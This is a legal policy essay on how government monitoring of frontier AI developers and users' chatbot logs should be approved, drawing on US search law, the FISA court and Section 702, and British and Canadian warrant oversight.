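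However, danger alone has never been enough. The four industries were also subject to detailed rules, usually including a licence, and frontier developers need no licence to train or sell a model. Executive Order 14409 even disclaims any intention to create a licence requirement. California's law has been in force only since January 2026, and it mostly requires documentation. The idea that people accept inspections when they enter the business is also hard to apply to today's developers, because they entered it before there were any inspections. In *Patel*, the Court refused to count general duties, such as holding a licence and meeting sanitary standards, because nearly every business would then qualify.

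The second argument seems stronger for now, but Congress could weaken it by passing a licensing law with regular inspections. Oddly, the exception lets a government reduce an industry's constitutional protection by regulating it more heavily. Landmark Legal Foundation complains that under the *Burger* test, regular searching can over time justify more searching. A drafter who relied on the exception would risk an unfavorable ruling on how to classify a new industry. A warrant procedure would avoid that question and add only a modest burden.

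### From visits to continuous feeds

The Court wrote these rules for inspectors who arrive, look around and leave. In two recent decisions, appeals courts tested them on equipment that records continuously.

#### The lobster boats

Maine requires lobstermen with federal permits to carry a GPS tracker that records the boat's position every minute. The tracker must stay on whenever the boat is in the water, even at the dock or on a family outing. Regulators want the data to manage the lobster stock, enforce the rules offshore and protect right whales from fishing lines.

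Frank Thompson, a Maine lobsterman, sued, and the federal appeals court in Boston ruled against him in November 2025 in *Thompson v. Wilson* (Thompson, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 5 October 2026, according to AP's *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman*. That refusal is not a ruling on the merits, so the appeals court's decision binds only the courts of its region.

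The lobsterman argued that Maine could have tracked boats less often, or only while they fished in federal waters. Judge Thompson answered that the necessity condition in *Burger* is about whether the state needs to search without a warrant at all. If it does, the method need only reasonably serve the state's purpose. She thought it futile for judges to work out how often a tracker must report to conserve lobsters.

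The Cato Institute and NFIB Small Business Legal Center's *Brief of the Cato Institute and National Federation of Independent Business* (2026) objects that an agency which needs some kind of warrantless inspection could then use continuous video or endless tracking. The brief argues that an exception to the warrant requirement should not allow more than a warrant could. Police with a warrant for a GPS tracker can use it for at most 45 days under the federal rules, or 60 under Maine's, it notes, whereas the lobster rule has no end date. The court's answer is reasonable as a limit on what judges should second-guess, but it leaves someone else to ask whether a less intrusive feed would do. In AI monitoring, the reviewer should ask that before the feed starts.

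Judge Thompson also held that the tracker solved the problem of discretion, because it records every boat in the same way, whereas an inspector decides where to go. That is true of the collection, but officials still choose which boats to look up afterwards. An analyst with a year of data-centre readings also has much more freedom to choose what to examine than an inspector who visits for an afternoon. Rules for a data feed therefore have to cover searches of the stored data as well as its collection.

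*Thompson* is a weaker precedent for AI than it may appear because each side conceded a point. The lobsterman had accepted in the lower court that his industry was closely regulated, and the appeals court held him to that. Maine had accepted that the tracking was a search. The court therefore did not decide either issue, and a dispute over AI would probably begin with both.

Reason reports that the trackers can also collect audio, which the rule does not require, although Maine describes the programme as collecting only locations. Landmark Legal Foundation notes that the rule does not stop the state from sharing the data with the police. A reviewer should base approval of a device on everything it can record, and should decide who else can have the data before any is collected.

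#### The gun shops

California requires firearms dealers to record video and sound on their premises around the clock and keep the recordings for a year. Dealers must withhold the recordings from almost everyone but release them under a search warrant. Several dealers and gun-rights groups sued, arguing that a search begins as soon as the camera starts recording.

In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states rejected that argument in *Richards v. Newsom*, with opinions by Judges Koh and Lee (2026). Writing for the majority, Judge Koh held that no search happens until the state intrudes on the property or gets access to the recordings. The dealers buy, install and control the equipment, and complying with a regulation does not make them agents of the state.

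Judge Lee dissented in part. He thought that constant audio recording would inhibit political conversation in gun shops, violating the First Amendment, and that the law gave inspectors too much freedom to enter dealers' homes. The majority replied that the plaintiffs had made neither argument, and that a vague fear of misuse is not enough to show a free speech violation. Even after this decision, a dealer can still challenge a particular search.

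The two cases suggest different designs for a feed. In Maine the data goes straight to the state, and both sides treated the collection itself as the search. In California the data stays with the business until an official has a legal basis to request it. The California design suits AI monitoring better. A developer or cloud provider could keep tamper-proof logs for a fixed period, and the agency would need approval to open them. The reviewer would then decide on a specific, reasoned request instead of approving an open-ended flow of data.

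But if compulsory recording is not a search, the Fourth Amendment places little limit on how much data a government can order companies to store. A law could require developers to keep every conversation for a year, and users would have no Fourth Amendment claim until someone looked at them. The stored conversations could also be stolen. The drafter therefore has to limit retention in the statute, because a court applying *Richards* would not.

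### Why users' logs are different

The regulatory search cases mostly protect the business. In *Patel*, the right to precompliance review belonged to the hoteliers, even though the registers described their guests. Giving the right to the business works for a company's own secrets, such as its training methods or chip purchases, because the company knows their value and will defend them. It works less well for conversations that, in the ordinary sense, belong to the company's users.

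The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026) gives users a stronger claim of their own. Police investigating a bank robbery had obtained a warrant for Google's location records of every phone within 150 metres of the bank around the time of the crime. The Court held that obtaining one user's records was a search, although Google held them and they covered only a short period. It did not decide whether the warrant was valid.

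As in *Carpenter*, the Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine. It likened the location records to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably see as their own even when Google stores them. Conversations with a chatbot closely resemble such documents. The Court did not rule on chatbots, and a regulator might argue that users need less protection from safety monitoring than from a criminal investigation. Still, an agency that obtained users' conversations with only a demand to the developer would take a large legal risk.

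For the same reason, a developer's consent should not be enough to exempt monitoring from approval. A company can agree to show the government its own model, but it is much less clear that it can waive its customers' privacy.

The procedure in *Chatrie* is also worth copying. Google first gave the police records without names, then further records for a shorter list of phones, and finally the names of three users. An agency that needs to study misuse of a model could start in the same way, with counts or anonymised extracts. The reviewer should approve each step separately. People can often reveal who they are in what they type, so removing names protects them less in conversations than in rows of a table.

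### A warrant procedure for technical inspections

The United States already has a law for a similar situation, where inspectors with technical expertise visit private sites that hold valuable secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors check that chemical plants are not making weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 sets the US procedure for these inspections, including the warrant rules in 22 U.S.C. § 6725.

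The government must first ask the owner or operator for consent, which they can withhold without giving a reason. If they refuse a routine inspection, the government applies to a judge for an administrative warrant and submits a sworn statement. Among other things, the statement must show that the treaty covers the plant and that officials selected it by the proper method, and it must specify what the inspectors will examine and for how long. The judge must issue the warrant if the statement meets the requirements.

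The standard is higher for a challenge inspection, in which another country accuses the United States of breaking the treaty at a particular site. If the owner refuses, the government has to get a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. A fair schedule is enough to justify a routine inspection because the plant is under no suspicion, but an accusation exposes the owner to more serious consequences and should come with evidence.

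The Act also keeps material such as financial, pricing, personnel and research data out of inspections as far as the treaty allows. An AI law should also exclude some material, but it should not copy this list, because research data may be what the inspectors need. A better list for AI would protect users' conversations, customer contracts and staff records unless the warrant names them.

The Act's default of hearing warrant applications ex parte, without the owner present, is also a poor fit for AI. By the time the government applies, the owner has usually refused consent and already knows that inspectors want to come. An AI statute could reverse the default and give the developer a hearing unless the agency persuades the judge that notice would let someone move chips or delete logs.

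### The European approach to business premises

European law relies less on prior approval and more on review afterwards. The European Court of Human Rights has extended the right to respect for one's home to business premises. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), it found a violation because competition officials had searched companies' offices and taken documents under very broad powers, without a judge's warrant. In *Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014), it made clear that inspecting without a warrant does not always violate this right. It found a violation in that case because the bakery company had no effective way to have a court examine afterwards whether the inspection had been justified and proportionate.

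EU competition law follows this pattern. The European Commission can order an inspection of a company's offices on its own authority. If the company resists and officials need the police, they may need a national judge's approval to use force. The judge can check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot question whether the inspection is necessary. Inspecting a private home always requires a judge's approval first.

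Review after an inspection can be effective. In a case about Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, the EU's highest court accepted in 2015 that the Commission needed no prior warrant. But it annulled two of three inspection decisions because officials had been briefed before the first search about a separate suspicion that the search did not cover. A company is well placed to bring such a case because it is present during the inspection, keeps copies of what the inspectors take, and can afford lawyers. Few users whose logs an agency has read have these advantages, so the European model is a better guide to inspecting data centres than to collecting conversations.

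### Matching collections to approvals

A workable scheme would look something like the table below. In places it is stricter than American constitutional law requires.

| Planned collection | Approval before it starts | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's reports about its own models | A statute or published rule | The company can contest a demand before any penalty |
| Model testing by agreement | Written consent, with no court involved | The agreement limits how the agency uses the results |
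| Routine inspection of a site, code or records | Consent, or else an administrative warrant | A neutral plan for choosing companies |
| Inspection on suspicion of a violation | Consent, or else a warrant on probable cause | An ex parte hearing only if notice would defeat the search |
| Feeds of chip locations or power readings | Programme approval for a fixed term | Rules for searching the stored data |
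| Cloud records about customers' computing | Programme approval, then separate approval to identify a customer | Anonymised data first |
| The conversations of an identified user | An individual warrant on probable cause | A limited period and subject |

Some collections will fall into more than one category. An incident report can include a conversation, for example, and a log of power use can reveal a customer's business. The stricter approval should then apply to the sensitive part, or the company should remove that part before it files the report. Otherwise an agency could use reports to get information that it would need a warrant to demand.

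Other departments can pressure a developer to consent. The agreement should therefore state that refusal has no consequences, and the reviewer should be able to ask the company in private why it agreed.

### Slobogin's case for legislation over warrants

Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, thinks warrants are the wrong tool for much of this monitoring. He coined the word "panvasive" for surveillance that covers large numbers of people, most of whom have done nothing wrong. A warrant depends on a reason to suspect someone, but a judge reviewing a camera network or a huge database has no suspect to consider. The judge must either refuse every such programme or approve it on grounds so general that the approval means little.

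Slobogin would instead treat these programmes like other government policies that affect the public. The legislature should authorise each kind of programme in specific terms. The agency should then publish draft rules, take comments, explain its choices, and apply the programme evenly to everyone in the affected group. Courts would enforce those requirements without having to decide whether each collection is reasonable. He relies on politics to protect the public, because voters can make the government stop a programme that burdens everyone alike, including people with influence.

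*Chatrie* offers some support for his doubts about warrants. Google received its first warrant of this type in 2016, 982 in 2018, and more than 11,000 in 2020. Each one could expose people who happened to be nearby. Thousands of separate approvals had created a national practice that no legislature had designed.

His approach suits much of the monitoring of developers. Developers are few and have good lobbyists, and a public rule about reporting or chip counts would draw detailed objections. Rules would also give developers warning, unlike a series of secret court orders.

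But politics protects people only if they know what the government is doing. An agency can publish a rule about collecting usage logs but keep its analysts' search terms secret. Foreign users have no vote, and people with unpopular opinions may find few allies. Rulemaking can also produce a public, even-handed rule that is still very intrusive. Maine's lobster rule, for example, applies to every federally permitted boat in its fleet and requires tracking even when a lobsterman takes his boat out on his day off.

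A rule written in advance also cannot decide whether a particular analyst has good reason to read a particular person's conversations. That depends on the facts of the case, which judges assess every day. Slobogin does not propose to abolish warrants for targeted searches, so the disagreement is narrower than it appears. It makes sense for the legislature to decide whether a feed can exist and what it can contain, and for the reviewer to decide whether to approve the programme's details and any search aimed at an identifiable person.

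### Emergencies

Monitoring sometimes has to start before a hearing, such as when a developer reports that someone has stolen a model's weights or that a user appears to be preparing an attack. A monitoring law therefore needs an emergency procedure, and the drafter has to decide who can use it, how soon a reviewer must look at the case, and what happens to the data if the reviewer says no.

| | Who can start | Deadline | If approval does not follow |
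|---|---|---|---|
| US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) | The Attorney General | Application to the court within seven days | Surveillance stops, with strict limits on using the information |
| Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, urgent interception | The minister who issues the warrant | A judicial commissioner decides by the end of the third working day after issue | The warrant lapses, and the commissioner can order destruction |
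| Rasser's proposal for AI models | A new AI security agency | Emergency review in 72 hours, written determination within 30 days | The restriction lapses |

Under FISA, the Attorney General can authorize emergency surveillance without a court order only after finding that there is no time to get one and that the facts would justify one. The Attorney General must tell a judge of the surveillance court when the surveillance begins and apply for an order by a set deadline, which was 24 hours in the original Act of 1978. Congress extended it to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008. If the court refuses the order, the government cannot use the information, or evidence derived from it, in legal proceedings. It cannot otherwise use or disclose what it learned about Americans without their consent, unless the Attorney General approves because the information indicates a threat of death or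 serious injury.

The British time limit is shorter, and the commissioner has more control over the data. After refusing a warrant, the commissioner can order officials to destroy what they collected or set conditions on keeping it. The Act has no urgent route for bulk interception, in which an agency collects communications on a large scale. The same distinction between targeted and bulk collection would suit AI monitoring, because an emergency can justify opening one customer's records immediately, but it is hard to think of one that justifies starting a permanent feed from every data centre.

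Rasser designed his procedure for restrictions on models, like those the Commerce Department imposed in June, not for collecting information about them. He wants Congress to create an agency with fixed leadership terms and emergency powers, subject to written determinations, strict time limits, proportionality and judicial review. In an acute case, the agency would have 72 hours to review a specific claim, such as a reported jailbreak, before it issued a temporary order. Independent testers would have to validate the finding, and the agency would have to publish or file a written determination within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse.

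He expects sceptics to ask how anyone could evaluate a frontier model in three days when developers test their own for months. He answers that the agency would be checking one claim against results it already had from routine testing before release. That is plausible for a jailbreak that others can repeat, but much less so for a claim that a model has a new general ability.

The automatic lapse is the part of Rasser's proposal most worth borrowing for monitoring. It gives the agency a reason to finish its paperwork, and the company does not have to sue to end the restriction. But thirty days is too long for access to people's conversations, because an agency can read them all in the first hour. The British limit of three working days would be safer. The proposal also does not cover data collected before approval is refused. Lifting a restriction returns the company to its earlier position,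 but an agency that stops collecting data still has what it already collected.

The agency can often avoid the problem by having records preserved while it seeks approval to read them. American officials can already require communications providers to preserve records for 90 days, renewable once, while the officials seek a court order. A monitoring law could let a duty officer order a developer to preserve logs immediately, but allow the agency to read them without prior approval only when someone could die or a stolen model could spread before a reviewer is available. The officer should record the reasons at the time so that the reviewer can judge the decision by what the agency knew then, not by what it later found.

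If the reviewer refuses approval, the agency may already have copied a conversation into a report, sent a warning to an ally or used the logs to train a classifier, so deleting the original file will not be enough. The statute should require the agency to record who received the information and what the agency made from it, and let the reviewer order each recipient to delete the information. It should exempt information needed to prevent a death, and the reviewer, not the agency, should decide when the exemption applies.

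## Approval by a court that hears only the government

The main working example of one-sided approval is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court), which Congress created in 1978. For most of its history it has approved surveillance of one target at a time. Since 2008 it has also approved yearly programmes under Section 702, in which officials choose the targets themselves. A review of AI monitoring could copy either procedure.

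### The judges

The Chief Justice picks the surveillance court's eleven judges from the federal trial courts for seven-year terms, without needing anyone's consent. The judges keep their ordinary posts, which they hold for life, and take week-long turns handling applications to the surveillance court. The court is independent in the most basic sense, because the intelligence agencies cannot choose or remove its judges.

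Critics worry more about the Chief Justice's role in choosing the court's judges. Republican presidents appointed all three people who have held that office since 1978, and a Chief Justice with settled views on policing could fill the court with like-minded judges. Senator Richard Blumenthal once proposed that the chief judges of the federal appeals courts each choose one member instead. An AI monitoring law could easily divide the appointments the same way.

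### Approving a single target

To monitor one target, the government must show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses the phone, account or building that would be monitored. A terrorist group can count as a foreign power. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the application must also describe the information officials want, how long the surveillance will last, and how they will limit what they collect about Americans. A judge cannot treat an American as a foreign agent solely because of activities that the First Amendment protects.

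Justice Department lawyers draft the application from facts the agency supplies. An officer swears to those facts and the Attorney General approves the filing, so the judge normally reads only the government's account of the target.

The court's own lawyers partly make up for this. Except in emergencies, the government must submit a draft application at least seven days before it wants a decision. According to a letter to the Senate from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2013), one of these lawyers reviews the draft before a judge considers it. The lawyer questions the government and writes an analysis for the judge that points out weaknesses. The judge can then approve the application, add conditions, ask for more information or hold a hearing.

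The judges sometimes refuse. In January 2025 the FBI asked to use a classified surveillance technique, and a judge turned it down. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the FBI had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, each of the places or accounts the FBI wanted to monitor.

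If a judge refuses an application, the government cannot take the same application to another judge. It can appeal to a three-judge Court of Review, whose members the Chief Justice also picks, and then to the Supreme Court. But when only the government appears, no one else can appeal an approval. The Court of Review heard its first appeal in 2002, 24 years after Congress created it. Since 2015 the FISA court has been able to refer difficult legal questions to it, but the judge has to recognize that a question is difficult. An AI monitoring law could let the developer appeal too, at least when the developer already knows about the monitoring.

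### Interpreting the grant rate

From 1979 to 2012 the court granted nearly 34,000 applications and refused about a dozen, and critics called it a rubber stamp. Judge Reggie Walton (2013), who then presided over the court, replied that the published figures covered only final applications, and that by then the government had often changed or dropped a draft because a judge had indicated it would fail. Vote Smart's *FISA Court*, which reprints his letter, reports that about a quarter of requests were substantively revised.

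Congress has since required a second count. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* counts applications from the draft stage, while the Justice Department still counts final ones. The Department of Justice (2026) gave both sets of figures for 2025 in its yearly report to Congress.

| Individual applications in 2025 | Courts' count, from the draft stage | Justice Department's count of final applications for electronic surveillance |
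|---|---|---|
| Total | 257 | 250 |
| Granted without changes | 157 | 242 |
| Modified | 82 | 8 |
| Denied in part | 15 | Not reported |
| Denied in full | 3 | 0 |
| Withdrawn | No separate figure | 0 |

The courts' total also includes applications for physical searches alone, which explains part of the gap between the totals. The courts do not list withdrawals separately, but their figures include drafts that the government withdrew after learning that the court would not grant them.

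The Justice Department counted every application for electronic surveillance as approved, while the judiciary counted 39% of what the government first proposed as changed or at least partly refused. The judiciary's figure is more informative, but it does not show whether the court is strict, because it would count a corrected address the same as a large cut in what officials can collect.

A high grant rate could mean that the court signs whatever it receives, or that it is demanding and government lawyers know its standards well enough to fix weak applications or not file them. Judges also refuse very few ordinary criminal wiretap applications. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to compare the drafts with the final orders and judge whether the changes mattered.

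An AI reviewer could make that comparison easier by keeping every draft and recording the reason for each change. Its yearly statistics could then separate clerical corrections from changes to whom the agency monitors, what it collects and how long it keeps the data.

### A yearly Section 702 approval

Before agencies collect foreigners' messages under Section 702, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence sign certifications, which describe the kinds of foreign intelligence the agencies want and last up to a year. The court has approved certifications on foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, the drug trade.

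The agency heads support each certification with sworn statements, and the government submits three sets of rules:

- Targeting procedures govern whom the agencies can monitor. Before collecting from an email address or phone number, an analyst must explain in writing why its user appears to be a foreigner abroad who is likely to have or receive relevant intelligence.
- Minimisation procedures limit how long the agencies keep information about Americans, how they use it and who else can have it. Reports usually replace an American's name with a phrase such as "a U.S. person".
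- Querying procedures govern searches of data already collected. A search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, and the agencies must record each search term that concerns an American.

A judge decides whether the package satisfies the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The judge also considers how well the agencies followed earlier rules, because the government must report every violation it identifies. If that record is bad enough, the court can limit or end the collection.

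The court used this power on 20 February 2025, when a judge refused to approve the drug certification even though the package generally met the legal requirements. The law lets agencies treat information about an American as foreign intelligence only if it is necessary to a purpose such as national defence, and the judge wanted the NSA's and CIA's rules to state that stricter standard explicitly. The government rewrote the rules, and the court approved the certification on 9 April.

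The judge never approves the individual targets. ODNI estimates that there were 349,823 of them in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before. In the same year, the court's individual orders covered about 606 people and groups. Justice Department lawyers review the NSA's targeting decisions after analysts make them, and the court hears about the mistakes they find. If nobody in the executive branch notices a mistake, the judge will probably not learn of it. In one ruling that the government has not released, the court reportedly criticised agencies for searching Americans' messages without logging the searches, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*

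Programme approval for AI monitoring would work much the same way. If an agency wanted records of people who asked a model for help with biological weapons, the reviewer could approve the category, the rules for choosing accounts and the limits on searches, but analysts would still decide which accounts fit. The reviewer should therefore examine a random sample of the accounts analysts chose, including ones with no reported error, before renewing the programme.

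### The bulk telephone records programme

The court's worst known legal mistake was accepting the government's broad reading of the word "relevant" in Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The section let the FBI obtain business records that were "relevant" to an authorised terrorism investigation. The government argued that this covered the records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, because analysts could not know in advance which calls would connect a terrorist to an accomplice and so needed to search the whole collection. The records listed the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said.

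The court accepted this argument on 24 May 2006. It renewed the programme about every 90 days, and many judges approved it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, which collects documents from American civil rights cases. The orders limited how the NSA could use the records. But the court did not publish a full explanation of why the statute allowed the programme until September 2013, after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of its orders.

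Once the programme was public, opponents could argue against it in open court. In December 2013 a judge in Washington found it probably unconstitutional, and eleven days later a judge in New York upheld it. In May 2015, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, the federal appeals court in New York held that Section 215 had never authorised it. The court reasoned that if "relevant" covered everybody's calls because some might prove useful later, the word would hardly limit the government. Congress ended the bulk collection that year. In *United States v. Moalin* (2020), the federal appeals court for the western states also found the programme unlawful but upheld the convictions in that case.

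The New York judge who upheld the programme had heard both sides, so the government's reading was not absurd, and an adversarial hearing might not have stopped the programme in 2006. But the FISA court would have had to answer the objection that two appeals courts later accepted. Different judges approved the programme dozens of times, but the later approvals added little support for the government's reading because each judge heard only the government and could rely on colleagues' earlier orders. Government lawyers had also misdescribed to the court how the NSA was using the records, but the broad reading of "relevant" was a legal error that accurate facts would not have corrected.

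A similar disagreement continues over Section 702. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* reports that the FISA court has rejected the argument that agencies need a warrant, or an exception to the warrant requirement, to search the collected data for an American's messages. A federal appeals court gave that argument some support in 2019, and a trial judge in the same case accepted it in December 2024.

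AI laws will contain words that can be read just as broadly. An agency with power to collect information "relevant to" catastrophic risk could argue that it needs every user's conversations, since any of them might contain a dangerous request. The statute can prevent this by listing the kinds of data the agency can collect and prohibiting bulk collection of conversations. The reviewer should also write full reasons the first time it accepts a new reading of the law, so that the next judge can examine the reasoning as well as the signed order.

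### The lapse of Section 702

Congress gave Section 702 an end date so that lawmakers would have to reconsider it. The statute lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the collection continues because a transition clause keeps existing orders in effect until they expire, and the FISA court had approved new certifications in March.

Sources differ by a day on when the certifications expire. *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026), by the Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, dates the approval to 17 March 2026 and calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA* (Macon, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Lee said at a Senate hearing in July that the certifications expire at midnight on 16 March. The government has not published the order, so outsiders cannot check which date is right.

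Before the lapse, supporters of renewal warned that companies might stop cooperating. Senator Chuck Grassley said he hoped the certifications would still apply but that this was "not a certainty" (Shutt, 2026, *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*). The Brennan Center responded that during a short gap between surveillance laws in 2008, Yahoo refused to obey an order issued under the expired law, and the FISA court made it comply. A company that refuses now would risk fines of $250,000 a day or more, and one that complies keeps its legal protection against customers' lawsuits.

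Events so far mostly support the Brennan Center. In November the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026). He still wanted a quick renewal in case companies began refusing to cooperate. In June, Defense One (2026) also raised doubts about whether agencies could add new targets under the old certifications.

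Congress has not agreed on a replacement. The House voted 235–191 in April to extend the law to 2029, but in June the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up the bill. Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, want to renew the law before the new Congress takes over in January. Himes expects the new Congress to pass a very different law. Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms. He told Sledge (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026) that he had never felt so close to achieving them.

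The main reform under debate would require a warrant to search Americans' data. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the FBI's own count of such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, a drop that opponents of a warrant can point to. Supporters reply that the FBI still approves its own searches and that its count leaves out any searches it did not log. As of mid-November, negotiators had not decided whether to attach a renewal to the yearly defence bill. More than 25 civil society groups had asked them not to, because attaching it would deny lawmakers a separate vote on a warrant.

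If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need an individual order for each target once the certifications expire. The court could not process hundreds of thousands of orders with its current staff, and many of today's targets would not qualify as foreign powers or their agents.

The transition clause avoids an abrupt stop, but it weakens the end date because lawmakers can miss the deadline by nine months without the collection ending. An AI monitoring law should state which activities stop when it expires. For example, it could let an agency finish testing a model it already has, but end feeds of users' data within 30 days and bar the agency from adding new accounts in the meantime.

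### Who has to assist

Section 702 works through companies, so its reach depends on which companies the government can compel. The older definition of these companies covered phone companies, email and cloud services, and other communications providers with access to people's messages. In 2022 the FISA court ruled that one company, whose name remains secret, did not meet that definition, and the Court of Review agreed in 2023. The New York Times later reported that the dispute concerned a data centre.

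Congress responded in April 2024 by widening the definition to include any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. The law exempts homes, hotels and similar public accommodation, restaurants and certain community facilities.

The new wording appears to cover a company that rents out space, power and cooling for other firms' servers, because its staff can reach the equipment, though they may never read a message. The wording could therefore cover the operator of a building where an AI developer runs its models, even if the developer owns all the chips.

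Marc Zwillinger, a lawyer who has served the FISA court as an amicus, warned during the debate that the change would reach data centres, business landlords and many others who merely have access to equipment. He argued that the wording was so broad that Congress had to exempt places like hotels and coffee shops. The Justice Department promised in a letter to use the new wording only for the type of provider in the secret case. That promise may have narrowed the practice, but a later administration could abandon it, and the public does not know exactly what type of provider that is.

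Even under the widened definition, Section 702 requires a foreign target abroad and a foreign intelligence purpose, so the NSA could not use it to inspect a frontier developer at will or to conduct a general audit of training runs. The wider definition might, however, let the government obtain a targeted foreigner's conversations with a chatbot through the data centre instead of the developer. The developer, which knows its users and has a reason to defend them, might then never learn of the order. No published ruling has settled whether a conversation with a machine counts as a communication under the statute.

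The definition lapsed in June with the rest of Section 702, except for orders still in effect. If Congress renews the law unchanged, the definition will return. A Senate bill, S. 3893, would narrow it and add a warrant requirement. An AI monitoring law could avoid the problem by naming the kinds of company it covers and requiring the agency to ask the developer first, unless the developer is under suspicion.

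### What AI monitoring could borrow

The FISA court has no general power to review the monitoring of AI developers, because its statutes concern foreign intelligence. Congress would have to give it that power or create a similar body. Parts of the court's procedure would work well for this kind of review.

The court can handle secret material. A reviewer may need to see a classified hacking benchmark or a working jailbreak, which the agency cannot safely put in a public file. The court's judges and cleared staff have read comparable material for almost fifty years, and the well-known 2013 leak came from an NSA contractor, not from the court. Secrecy is therefore a poor reason to have no reviewer, though it does justify giving the reviewer secure premises.

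Having to put its case in writing and answer questions from the court's staff lawyers may also lead an agency to drop a weak request before any judge sees it. The court can attach binding conditions, demand reports on violations and refuse to renew an approval. Nobody has comparable powers over the testing programme under Executive Order 14409. A reviewer of data-centre feeds with such powers could, for example, forbid the agency to share the readings with the police, and suspend the feed if it did.

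The court is much less suited to technical disputes. The judge who refused the drug certification found a missing legal standard in the agencies' rules, a task lawyers do well. Seven days with a legal analyst would not be enough to find a flaw in a hacking benchmark, so a body reviewing AI monitoring would need its own technical staff and, for important claims, time to repeat the agency's tests.

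A one-sided hearing is also poorly suited to this monitoring, since developers usually know about it already. The reviewer should hear the developer by default and exclude it only from the parts of the case that involve classified evidence or a surprise inspection.

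## Approval by ministers with independent commissioners or boards

In Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, a minister approves intrusive surveillance first, and an independent commissioner or board then confirms the decision or blocks it if it is unlawful. The minister answers to parliament for the operation. Germany has a similar second check on orders from the head of its foreign intelligence service. Each country has had to decide how closely the reviewer examines the original decision, and anyone drafting an AI monitoring law would have to do the same.

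### Britain's double lock

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an agency that wants to intercept messages or hack a device applies to a minister, who decides whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, who must have held high judicial office, then reviews the minister's decision. The warrant takes effect only if the commissioner approves it. For some police warrants, a chief constable decides instead of a minister.

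More than 600 public authorities have investigatory powers of some kind, according to *Lord Leveson* (2026), a notice from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office. Only the most intrusive powers need approval from both a minister and a judicial commissioner. For records of who contacted whom, an official in the commissioner's office usually decides alone, so judges don't have to review hundreds of thousands of simpler requests.

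Commissioners must apply the principles of judicial review, in which a judge checks whether an official acted lawfully rather than making the decision again. When Parliament debated the Act, critics feared that commissioners would ask only whether the minister had followed the procedure and avoided an irrational result. But British courts examine decisions more closely when fundamental rights are at stake, and ask whether the measure is proportionate. The Act also requires commissioners to take enough care to meet its privacy duties. A commissioner reviewing AI monitoring could therefore refuse to let an agency read ten thousand people's conversations to find one suspect, but would probably defer to the minister on how dangerous a model is.

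A commissioner who refuses a warrant must give written reasons, and the minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the office, to decide. In 2024 the commissioners refused 13 of the roughly 7,200 applications they had the power to refuse, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Eight concerned hacking and three retaining material covered by lawyer-client confidentiality. The other two were for an interception warrant and a warrant for a class of bulk datasets about people.

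In another 93 cases, commissioners asked the applicant for clarification, and they approved most of those applications after the applicant explained or revised them. Like the FISA court's grant rate, the number of refusals understates the commissioners' influence, though these figures don't show how much the revised applications changed.

Bulk warrants are the closest British equivalent to programme approval for AI monitoring. Commissioners considered 80 of them in 2024 for interception, hacking and communications records, and approved them all.

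The commissioners depend on the government for money and documents. The Home Office funds their work, and the Home Secretary signs many of the warrants they review. For 2025–26 she gave the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before, although demand was rising. IPCO had already cut the number of commissioners and the days they work. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to show the Investigatory Powers Commissioner certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority, and the government did not release them until September 2024. An AI monitoring law should give the reviewer a budget that the monitoring ministry does not set and a right to documents, enforceable in court.

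### Canada's Intelligence Commissioner

Canada gives the second decision to one person, the Intelligence Commissioner, who must be a retired judge. The commissioner reviews certain activities of Canada's signals intelligence agency, CSE, and its security service, CSIS, that might otherwise break Canadian law or intrude on Canadians' privacy. Lux Ex Umbra's *What the overseer saw* (2026), a post on a specialist blog, explains that a minister's authorisation lasts up to 12 months and takes effect only if the commissioner approves it.

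The commissioner uses the material the minister had to decide, normally within 30 days, whether the minister's conclusions were reasonable. For a conclusion to be reasonable in Canadian law, the reasoning must be intelligible and justify the result in light of the facts and the statute. The commissioner can therefore approve a conclusion that he would not have reached.

In 2025 the commissioner, Simon Noël, received 14 authorisations, the most in any year since the post began in 2019. He approved 13 in full and one in part, according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *Intelligence Commissioner's 2025 Annual Report tabled in Parliament* (2026).

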